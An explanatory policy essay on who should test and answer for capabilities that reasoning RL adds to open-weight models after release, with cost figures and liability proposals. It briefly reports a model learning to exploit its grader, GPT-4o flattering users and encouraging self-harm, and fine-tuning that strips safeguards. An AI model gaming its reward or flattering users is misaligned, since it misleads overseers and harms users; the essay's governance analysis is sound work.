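# Who should answer for capabilities that reinforcement learning adds to open-weight AI models after release

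## How an open model gains capabilities after release

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Examples include the Qwen models from Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, the Llama models from Meta, the American owner of Facebook, and the models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory. Since early 2025, outsiders have had a public and fairly cheap method for making such models better at mathematics and programming. This has sharpened an older argument about how much a company should have foreseen, prevented or paid for if an ability that someone else adds to its model turns out to be dangerous. People's positions depend partly on what the method costs and on how much of the new ability was already in the published model.

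### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model is a calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers that determine how the calculation runs. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source" models because many releasers (the organisations that train a model and publish its weights) withhold the training data and much of the code. Nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without those, but a downstream trainer (anyone other than the releaser who trains the model further) needs only the weights. Özcan and colleagues also point out that a releaser cannot withdraw a model after release, because copies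 circulate indefinitely, and that licence terms are hard to enforce. For example, Chinese users allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes, which its licence prohibited.

The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model in batches, slightly adjusting the weights after each one so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal, including mathematics and code, but continues text and does not reliably follow instructions or work through a problem at length.

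All training after the initial pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies questions with good answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers and the developer rewards the better ones; for chatbots, the reward has usually come from a second model that imitates human preferences. Post-training used to take a small share of the computing. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours for it out of a total of 2.788 million (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour). The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

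### One step of reasoning RL

Reasoning RL is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper that Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes a version that outside groups have since adopted with small changes.

In each training step, the model writes several separate answers to a question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and shows its working for each. A program then scores the answers without grading the working. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the submission against test cases. DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the working between the right markers.

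The next part of the step compares each answer with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group. The result, A_i, is called the advantage. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The training software then changes the weights to make the tokens of the first and fourth answers a little more probable and those of the second and third a little less. Two mechanisms keep the change small. One caps how far a single update can usefully move the probability of an answer, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. Some later research groups have dropped the penalty. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps,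 each with 32 questions and 512 answers.

Under this formula, if all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all four are right. Reasoning RL with right-or-wrong rewards therefore needs questions that the model already gets right some of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already hold substantial potential for complex reasoning. They write that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to pick out and strengthen. In their account, unlocking this potential takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, all of which an outsider can obtain. A releaser can therefore fairly say that it never trained the finished ability into its model, but a critic can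 fairly reply that the releaser supplied most of the raw material.

The need for a reliable checker also limits the method. Where no program can verify an answer, as with essays, developers fall back on a second model to grade it, and the model in training tends to learn to exploit the grader's flaws. Guo and colleagues show a run in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. For the same reason, the method probably adds some dangerous capabilities more easily than others. A program can test whether an attack breaks into a practice computer, but not whether a written protocol for growing a pathogen would work in a laboratory.

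### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained, and what it cost

DeepSeek-R1-Zero drew attention to the capabilities RL can add in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reasoning RL directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first and no human examples of reasoning. On the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer during training, with more checking and backtracking.

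A bare base model is a low starting point for measuring that gain, partly because it lacks the habit of answering in the required form. DeepSeek's ordinary chat version of V3 scored 39.2% on the same problems, and compared with that score the gain is a doubling instead of a fivefold rise. Even the 39.2% owes something to reasoning RL, because DeepSeek used the output of an R1-series model in V3's post-training. The AIME problems may also have leaked into the pretraining text. Guo and colleagues filtered for overlaps but concede that their filter cannot catch paraphrases. A Chinese olympiad held after the base model's data cutoff is a cleaner test, and it confirms a large improvement, with R1-Zero scoring 88.1% against the chat version's 43.2%.

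The RL run was also cheap. It used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* uses the same rate and puts pretraining at 2.664 million GPU-hours and $5.328 million, so the RL run took just under 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek then made a more polished model, DeepSeek-R1, through further rounds of fine-tuning and RL. The whole programme, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours and cost $294,000.

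Both sets of figures cover only the final runs. The V3 report excludes earlier research and failed variants, and R1's cost table omits DeepSeek's preparatory trials on a smaller model. Someone who repeats a published recipe can skip much of that groundwork, so the low figure is closer to a downstream trainer's full cost than to DeepSeek's. MiniMax-M1, another large Chinese model, also had a low reported cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 258,000 H800 GPU-hours and $0.53 million for its RL stage.

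R1-Zero shows how much ability a small amount of further training can add to a base model, but DeepSeek had built and released that model itself and knew it better than anyone. Training runs by other groups are needed to show whether groups that did not build the model can do the same.

### Runs by outside groups

In January 2026 Nous Research, an American AI company, released NousCoder-14B, a model built from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. According to Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, the training used 24,000 programming problems and ran for four days on 48 of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is about 4,600 GPU-hours. The B200 is newer and more expensive than the H800, but even at $6 per GPU-hour the training would cost less than $30,000. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest programming problems, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 60.8% to 67.9%.

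It isn't clear that RL produced all of those seven points. The trained model scored only 63.4% with a limit of about 41,000 tokens for working through a problem, and the rest of the gain appeared when Nous Research doubled that limit. Its results table gives the untrained model the same score at both limits, which suggests that nobody reran that model at the higher one. Before any of this training, Qwen3-14B already solved 75% of the problems at least once when given a group of attempts, which is more than the trained model solves on the first try. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be that the model more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. The group score also rose, to between 78% and 79%, so the model seems able to solve some problems that it couldn't before.

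Four organizations contributed to an earlier model. Alibaba published the base model, Qwen2.5-14B. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on answers that R1 had generated and published the result. Agentica, an open-source project, then worked with Together AI to apply RL to DeepSeek's version. Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* reports a rise from 53% to 60.6% on an earlier edition of LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek was both a downstream trainer of Alibaba's model and the releaser of the model that Agentica trained.

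The most ambitious of these outside runs came from the American company Prime Intellect. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, took the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published, and put it through supervised fine-tuning and then RL. Z.ai had also post-trained that base model itself, which allows an unusually direct comparison between an outsider and the releaser. The outsiders did better on every benchmark they ran:

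| Benchmark | Z.ai's own version | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.6% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 61.5% | 69.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 74.4% |

If Z.ai had used its own finished version to estimate what the base model could become, its estimate would have been six to eight points too low in mathematics and code. Scores were still rising when Senghaas and colleagues stopped training. The project used 512 H200 chips over two months, including trial runs. If the chips ran day and night, that is over 700,000 GPU-hours, seven times what R1-Zero took, and would cost around $1.5 million at DeepSeek's rate. RL does not account for all of the gain, because Prime Intellect also fine-tuned the model on data that consisted largely of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a third company's open model.

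The smallest post-training projects still cost very little. *Glasseek* (October 2026), which trains a small Qwen model to answer questions by searching the web, reports about 240 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 1,536 of RL. The work also doesn't have to happen in one data centre. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with RL on machines around the world. Prime Intellect publishes its training software, data and recipe with the stated aim of letting everyone post-train their own models.

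Outside developers can therefore add capabilities to a released model, with two qualifications. First, NousCoder and DeepCoder started from models that already had reasoning training, and their gains of seven or eight points were far smaller than those seen when starting from a base model. Second, the benchmarks are mathematics and programming contests, which measure reasoning and are at best an indirect sign of danger. Guo and colleagues warn, however, that better reasoning can make a model's harmful plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its built-in protections.

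### Why a small run can escape a compute threshold

Lawmakers often single out the most powerful models with a training-compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the law presumes that a model warrants extra duties. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and a developer can calculate the total without testing the model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. If an hour of RL involves as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining, which is probably an overestimate, R1-Zero added about 10²³ FLOP.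 That raised the total from 2.9 to 3.0 × 10²⁴, while the AIME score rose fivefold. A model that starts just under the threshold could cross it this way, but most would not. If the original model is already above the threshold, a later run of this size is still far too small to count as a major training effort in its own right. It also falls well short of one third of the original compute, the level at which the European Commission's guidelines make a downstream trainer the legal provider of the modified model.

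### Testing, reducing risk and paying

People who say the releaser or the downstream trainer should be "responsible" may mean that this party must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risk, or pay when someone comes to harm. The DeepCoder chain, which runs from Alibaba to Agentica, shows why these duties can fall to different parties.

Agentica was better placed than Alibaba to test the finished model, because Alibaba would have had to forecast the effect of training it had not done. But good tests for dangerous abilities require money and specialists, and small groups are short of both. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) anticipated this problem in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, before reasoning RL was in wide use. They argued that fine-tuning lets people add capabilities without the prohibitive expense of pretraining, and that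 it seems difficult to impose the cost of evaluation on scattered developers who may be anonymous.

Testing alone does not reduce the risk, since a company can find something alarming in a model and publish it anyway. Before publication, Alibaba could have removed dangerous material from the training data or kept the weights to itself. It could also have tried to make the weights resist harmful retraining, though Chan and colleagues could point only to early research on this. After publication, Alibaba had no control over the copies. DeepSeek and Agentica each decided what capabilities to train, what safeguards to keep and whether to publish the result.

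The question of who pays arises only after harm has occurred, and the party that pays need not be at fault. A legislature could make a releaser pay, even one that tested carefully, because the releaser is the only party with money and insurance. It could also excuse a releaser that tested carefully, or charge the person who misused the model, who may have no money or be impossible to find. Whether Alibaba should have run more tests on Qwen is therefore a separate question from whether it should compensate the victims of a person who misuses DeepCoder.

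## The case for making the releaser assess and answer for later gains

Until Alibaba publishes a model, nobody can test it without Alibaba's permission, and afterward Alibaba can't take it back. Those who would put the duty on the releaser therefore argue that, before releasing the weights, a company should find out what others could cheaply turn the model into, and that it should bear some of the consequences if it goes ahead.

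Z.ai, which released the base model that Prime Intellect turned into INTELLECT-3, wrote one of the fullest statements of this view with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer should judge open weights by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from them through fine-tuning. The assessment should track "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible". INTELLECT-3 is a fair example of an outsider doing this, since Prime Intellect got more out of the base model than Z.ai had.

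People who accept this argument still disagree about what follows from it. Tse and colleagues want releasers to test models and, in bad cases, withhold them, but they leave open who is responsible after someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. Few people outright defend the full view, in which the releaser is also liable.

### From cheap fine-tuning to cheap reasoning

The idea goes back to 2023, when the worry was ordinary fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues collected evidence that fine-tuning was getting cheaper. For example, a method called LoRA had cut the number of values trainers had to adjust in GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, by a factor of about 10,000. They reasoned that more people would attempt attacks as the cost fell, since the benefit to an attacker would stay the same. They judged that cheaper fine-tuning would also help defenders, but would help attackers more. Their example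 was a small group planning a chemical attack, though they conceded that the models of the time did not seem useful for that.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers deciding whether to release a model assess how someone might fine-tune it for misuse, and give testers the access they need to try. They also thought that adding a dangerous ability would be harder than removing a safety filter, because it would take computing power, skill and a dataset that taught the ability.

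Reasoning RL has since made the dataset much easier to get where a program can check the answers, because the trainer no longer needs worked examples. The obstacle that Seger and colleagues described remains for most laboratory work.

When it was hard to add capabilities to a released model, a releaser could reasonably focus on testing what the model would do once someone had removed its refusals. Now that adding capabilities is easier, the releaser also has to test how much more capable someone could make the model.

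Expert opinion has moved some way towards this view. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, gives the original developer the main responsibility for misuse tests before release and downstream trainers a supporting role. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models before release to test how far they could be misused, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both treat such tests as necessary for any serious estimate of an open model's risks.

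*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four criteria for open models and applies them to 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

Even careful releasers tend to test for the older worry, that someone will remove a model's refusals. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the American company Thinking Machines in July 2026, describes how the company trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on weapons and hacking tasks. It found them comparable to existing open models. These tests measured what Inkling could do once it stopped refusing, but not what a month of reasoning RL on hacking problems might add. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can raise a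 model's performance well above its advertised scores, and that researchers do not yet understand these "capability overhangs" well in open models.

### What the releaser knows

A releaser knows what went into the training data, which earlier versions failed and how the model responded to further training. Some releasers have also run reasoning RL on the same base model, as DeepSeek had within about a month of releasing V3. Such a company has already measured what RL adds in mathematics and code, and could test the resulting model for dangerous abilities with little extra work. If it publishes only the base model, it may know of a gain that the public does not.

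But a releaser's knowledge of later gains is limited. Z.ai's own post-trained version was a poor guide to what Prime Intellect would achieve with different data, and another group would have used a different dataset again. Casper and colleagues say it is impractical to test every combination of algorithm, learning rate, training length and dataset, and that the dataset alone makes a large difference. A releaser's own run can therefore show that a gain of a certain size is possible, but it can't rule out a larger one.

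Only the releaser and those it gives access can test a model before release. The downstream trainer will eventually know the finished model better than the releaser does, but when the releaser has to decide whether to release, that trainer hasn't started work and may not have heard of the model.

### No way to recall the weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the closed models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. Releasing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem either because, as Seger and colleagues point out, someone who is exploiting a flaw has no reason to install the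 fix.

A company that waits to release a model's weights can still release them later, but a mistaken release is permanent. Cheap RL makes this asymmetry worse because training methods keep improving after release. If a model passes every test in January and is released, someone who develops a better training method in June can still apply it to that model.

But waiting also harms people. Chan and colleagues observe that researchers need open models to study how AI systems fail, and that volunteers adapt them to minority languages that no large developer would support. The argument also applies to anyone who publishes weights, because Agentica cannot recall DeepCoder any more than Alibaba can recall Qwen. Alibaba's release came first and made DeepCoder possible, which is a good reason to want tests from Alibaba but does not excuse Agentica.

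### One company or thousands

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A regulator could not examine them all, but it could write to the developers of the 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed. Chan and colleagues doubted that even a dedicated organisation could keep pace with everything downstream trainers produce. They also described how people can train separate skills into copies of one base model and merge the results, for instance combining a model that has learned a language with one that has learned a task. Nobody in such a group has to build the final combination alone, and the releaser of the base model may be the only party they have in common.

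This argument is strongest for small runs. A project like NousCoder costs under $30,000, which is affordable for people whom no regulator will ever identify. INTELLECT-3 was a far bigger run, and the company behind it, Prime Intellect, is easy to find. If the concern is large gains from large runs, there are fewer downstream trainers to find than the Hugging Face total suggests.

National borders are a more serious difficulty. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the United States should review open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. MacCarthy answers the objection that published weights spread everywhere in minutes by noting that most people get them from Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, all of which a US ban can reach. MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and data centres are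 harder to reach, and looks to an agreement with China. Without one, a strict country can bind its own releasers, but downstream trainers can start from a model published elsewhere. Something like this happened in 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests.

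### Who gains from the improvements

Releasers benefit from publishing weights. Seger and colleagues describe downstream developers as free labour for the original company, which can use their best ideas in its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Some releasers have a more direct interest. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines put Inkling's weights on Hugging Face and also offered fine-tuning of the model on Tinker, its customisation platform. It seems fair that a company which profits when others modify its model should share responsibility when a modification goes wrong.

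Most of the benefit, however, probably goes to people other than the releaser. Seger and colleagues also note that a company which gives a model away captures less of the wealth it creates, because users profit without paying for access. Releasers can also benefit from each other's models. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, in the last stage of training Inkling. If profit creates responsibility, Thinking Machines is responsible both as a releaser and as a user of Moonshot's work. Profit is a reasonable basis for deciding who should pay but a poor one for deciding who should test, because a university that publishes a model for research may gain nothing from it, even though the model could be just as dangerous.

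### Three strengths of the duty

A legislature that accepted these arguments would still have to choose how much to require. The lightest requirement is a duty to test the model and publish the results. This fits the argument from knowledge, because the releaser would have to share information that only it has or can easily get. The releaser would still decide whether to release the model. Downstream trainers would learn which abilities to watch for, and governments and security teams would get some warning.

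A stronger version makes release depend on the results. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the weights, provided the risk stays acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone it restricts access or releases in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. The argument from irreversibility supports this version, since a test has little value if a bad result changes nothing. Thinking Machines followed a voluntary form of it with Inkling, and MacCarthy would have the government enforce one. The hard part is deciding who sets the threshold for acceptable risk. Özcan and colleagues complain that each company now sets its own, so one can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

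The most demanding version would require the releaser to pay for harm. Seger and colleagues mention liability law, along with licensing and fines, as one way for a government to enforce safety measures, and call for work on the costs and legal feasibility of each. They don't make a detailed case for requiring Alibaba to pay for what someone does with DeepCoder, and the four arguments don't quite amount to one either. The releaser's profit is a reason to make it pay, and so is the difficulty of finding anyone else who could. But the argument from what a releaser knew, or could have found out, supports payment only for harm from gains it should have foreseen, which is close to the ordinary legal idea of negligence.

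### Where the duty would end

The main objection to all three versions is that the duty has no natural limit. Anyone may improve a released model, using methods not yet invented, and a trainer who spent as much as the original developer could turn a harmless model into almost any other. No company can test for that, and a company that had to answer for it might well stop publishing its models. Seger and colleagues favour testing, but accept that later fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that no test before release could reveal.

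The best reply is to limit the duty to gains that a stated budget could produce within a stated time. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, proposes something close to this for safety tests. Before testing, a developer would write down what kind of adversary it has in mind, including its skills, money and time, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Zhang wants to make test results comparable and easier to interpret. But a written description also limits the duty, because a company that has tested properly against the stated adversary has met it.

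The rule's budget should reflect what capable, legitimate groups are likely to spend on models they publish. A terrorist group may have little money and no experience of training models, so a budget based on its means could be too low. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can alter a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A team that uses reasoning RL need not mean any harm. Prime Intellect can publish a better reasoner for good purposes, and a criminal can then remove its safeguards at little expense.

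Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a regulator made releasers cover any gain that someone could achieve with 5% of the original training compute within a year of release. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours in all, so the budget would be about 139,000 GPU-hours, or $279,000 at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour. Treating all the chips as equal, the runs described earlier compare with it as follows:

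| Training project | GPU-hours | Share of DeepSeek-V3's total | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.6% | Yes |
| The whole R1 programme, including R1-Zero | 147,000 | 5.3% | No |
| A project the size of INTELLECT-3 | about 700,000 | 25% | No |

R1-Zero, with its fivefold gain on the AIME problems, falls within the limit. Under such a rule, DeepSeek could not have published V3 and then disclaimed responsibility for reasoning at that level. The full R1 programme falls just outside the limit, which shows how arbitrary the exact figure is. One test run at the full budget would have added 5% to a training bill of about $5.6 million. Separate runs for hacking and biology, or for several training recipes, would have multiplied that cost. But DeepSeek was going to train R1-Zero anyway and could have used it as one of the tests.

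A percentage works badly for very small and very large models. If the original training cost $500,000, 5% is $25,000, slightly less than NousCoder's four days of training would cost at $6 per GPU-hour. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 5% is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. A fixed sum of money, which the regulator could revise as computing gets cheaper, might be more sensible. The regulator would also not need to know the original training compute, which a releaser may not have published.

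A limit on training compute also misses some gains. INTELLECT-3 was trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, but Prime Intellect's GPU-hours don't include the compute used to produce R1. NousCoder's score rose by several points when Nous Research let the model work for longer. A workable rule would have to specify whether the releaser's tests must use the best training data that other open models can generate, how long the tested model may work, and which tools it gets.

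The one-year period creates a different problem, because the releaser has to test on the first day with the methods available then. It can leave a margin for later improvement. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. The releaser could also repeat the tests after six months with any recipes that had appeared since. If the results were bad, it could not recall the weights, but it could warn hosting sites and the people who defend likely targets. The duty would not cover gains made in the second year, even though the weights would still be in circulation.

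These limits suit testing and release decisions better than they suit payment. If the releaser had to compensate victims whenever the later training stayed below 5%, a downstream trainer facing a claim would have an incentive to report a figure just under 5%, and nobody could check that figure if the run was anonymous. The releaser would also pay in full for harm from a modification just under 5% and nothing for harm from one just over it, even though it had contributed almost equally to both models. A legislature that wanted compensation would need a way to divide the cost between the releaser and the downstream trainer.

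## The case for placing the duty on whoever does the later training

Agentica, not Alibaba, chose the problems and rewards that produced DeepCoder. Some people therefore think that whoever trains a published model further should test the new version and answer for it.

### The argument from control

Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a free program for building websites, sets out the principle in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, Buytaert holds that person responsible because they control the site. The Drupal project answers for what it controls. When someone reports a security flaw, for instance, the project keeps it private while preparing a fix and then tells site owners to upgrade.

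Publishing a model's weights divides control that a company usually keeps when its model is closed. The releaser controls the original training, the tests and the decision to publish. A hosting site controls what it displays about a model's origin. A product builder controls which data and tools the model can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. Buytaert wants the law to give each party duties at the point where it can still prevent harm, as separate rules already do for carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol to drivers.

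Buytaert's list of duties doesn't cover groups that retrain a model. Such a group fits best among the model creators, since it runs a training process, can test the result and decides whether to release it. Agentica would then have the same duties for DeepCoder that Alibaba has for Qwen. Alibaba would still have to answer for its own testing and release decisions, as Buytaert expects of the original creator.

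Whoever controls the later training can also examine the finished model and knows what it is for. That knowledge helps in choosing tests, because a model trained to find software flaws needs different tests from one trained to teach algebra.

Companies that publish weights stand to benefit from this principle. In March 2026 Moonshot congratulated the American company Cursor on a programming model that Cursor had made from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot called Cursor's heavy use of RL part of "the open model ecosystem we love to support" but did not say who should test the resulting model.

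The principle is more useful for assigning blame than for preventing harm. A criminal who trains a model to write ransomware has full control over it but will ignore any duty to test it. A duty on trainers can only change the behaviour of people who intend to obey the law or fear getting caught.

### How regulators could treat trainers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine the options in detail in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, mainly for the EU and the UK. All three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies a model someone else developed, whether by changing its weights or building tools around it.

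Williams and colleagues describe two ways that later work adds risk. It can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, because even training on harmless and commonly used data can make a model more willing to follow harmful instructions. It can also improve the model's abilities. They cite earlier research that measured such improvements by how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same result. Most of the techniques studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. However, there are few verified cases of a modification causing harm, which Williams and colleagues think may be because the cause is hard to prove.

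They compare three approaches, which a government could combine:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on downstream trainers | A regulator can act directly against a risky modification | The regulator has to supervise thousands of varied and often small groups |
| Duties on the original developer | There are few such companies, and most have money and expertise | They cannot foresee every modification |
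| Voluntary guidance and existing liability law | The government needs no new regulatory system | Small groups may ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove carelessness |

A law that barred only the original developer from training on certain data would leave a loophole, because the company could set up a subsidiary to do it. Many of the measures available to an original developer, such as checking who its customers are or monitoring what they train, also work only while the company hosts the model itself.

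Williams and colleagues also look at how other industries handle changes to a product. A company that makes a generic medicine must show that it is equivalent to the original. In the EU and the UK, the maker of a licensed medicine can notify regulators of a minor change but needs approval for a major one. In aviation, a company that wants to add a new wingtip to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, and to get it must test how the part affects the whole aircraft. A large enough redesign can require a new certificate.

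Chemical and food laws require more of suppliers. Under EU rules, companies that sell ingredients for explosives must verify that buyers have a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. In the United States, makers of food additives must provide directions for safe use. EU food businesses must know who supplied each product and whom they sold it to, so regulators can trace contamination in both directions.

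The medicine and aviation rules support a duty on the trainer, because they require whoever makes a change to show that it is safe. But those rules work partly because regulators approved the original product. A trainer can't usefully show that a modified model is as safe as the original if nobody has established how safe the original was. Regulators can also police physical goods more easily than models, since an airline can't hide an unapproved wing but a trainer can copy a model to another country in minutes.

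Williams and colleagues recommend starting with a legal requirement that original developers consider how others might modify their models, along with voluntary guidance for both original developers and later trainers. Governments would watch for harm from modified models and add duties for later trainers if those measures proved inadequate.

One proposed version of the duty would cover a trainer only if it had modified a model that the law already regulated. The trainer would then have duties if it had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had some other reason to believe that the new version could pose an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The trainer would have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that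 it had taken effective precautions.

The first condition would exempt some important cases. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the EU's training-compute threshold, so if the law regulated only models above that threshold, someone could turn V3 into a much stronger reasoner without taking on any duties. Williams and colleagues accept that a weaker model could become unacceptably risky after large improvements, but they want the duties placed on trainers to reinforce the existing rules without extending them to new models.

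### Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2 model shows how much of the work a later trainer can do. Cursor launched it in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger admitting that the omission was a mistake.

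Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. The company first continued pretraining Kimi on text that was mostly code. It then used RL to train the model on programming tasks in copies of the environment its customers use, where the model could search files, edit them and run commands.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. eWEEK and Digital Applied (2026) report the same figure, but The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different claim. Cursor's technical report gives no compute totals, so the split depends on Robinson's statement. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor made from the same Kimi model, Cursor says its own training accounted for 85%.

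If Robinson is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the base model. That is nine times the threshold at which the one-third rule would make Cursor the new model's provider in Europe. R1-Zero's training, by contrast, added about 4% to the compute used for its base model.

Cursor's tests show how the results changed. Where Moonshot has published a different score for its own model, it appears in brackets:

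| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 47.3% (50.8%) | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs to public software) | 65.1% (73.0%) | 73.7% |

The gain is largest on Cursor's own benchmark, which resembles the training tasks most closely. It almost disappears on SWE-bench Multilingual if Moonshot's score is the fairer one. Terminal-Bench, where Composer 2 gained 11 to 14 points, is probably the best guide of the three.

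Moonshot could have tested K2.5 before publishing it and trained it further on public programming problems, but it could not have known which tasks Cursor would choose. A trial run with 5% of Moonshot's original compute would have used a sixtieth of the compute that Cursor later used. When Cursor compared Kimi with rival base models, it deliberately ignored benchmarks of their skill as programming agents, because RL can change those abilities drastically.

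Cursor did find other ways to judge a base model's potential. It tested each candidate's programming knowledge, and Kimi scored 83.2% against 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. In a separate experiment on a smaller Qwen model, versions better at predicting code before RL also earned higher rewards after it. A releaser could use similar measurements to estimate which of its models would respond well to training, though not exactly what they would learn to do.

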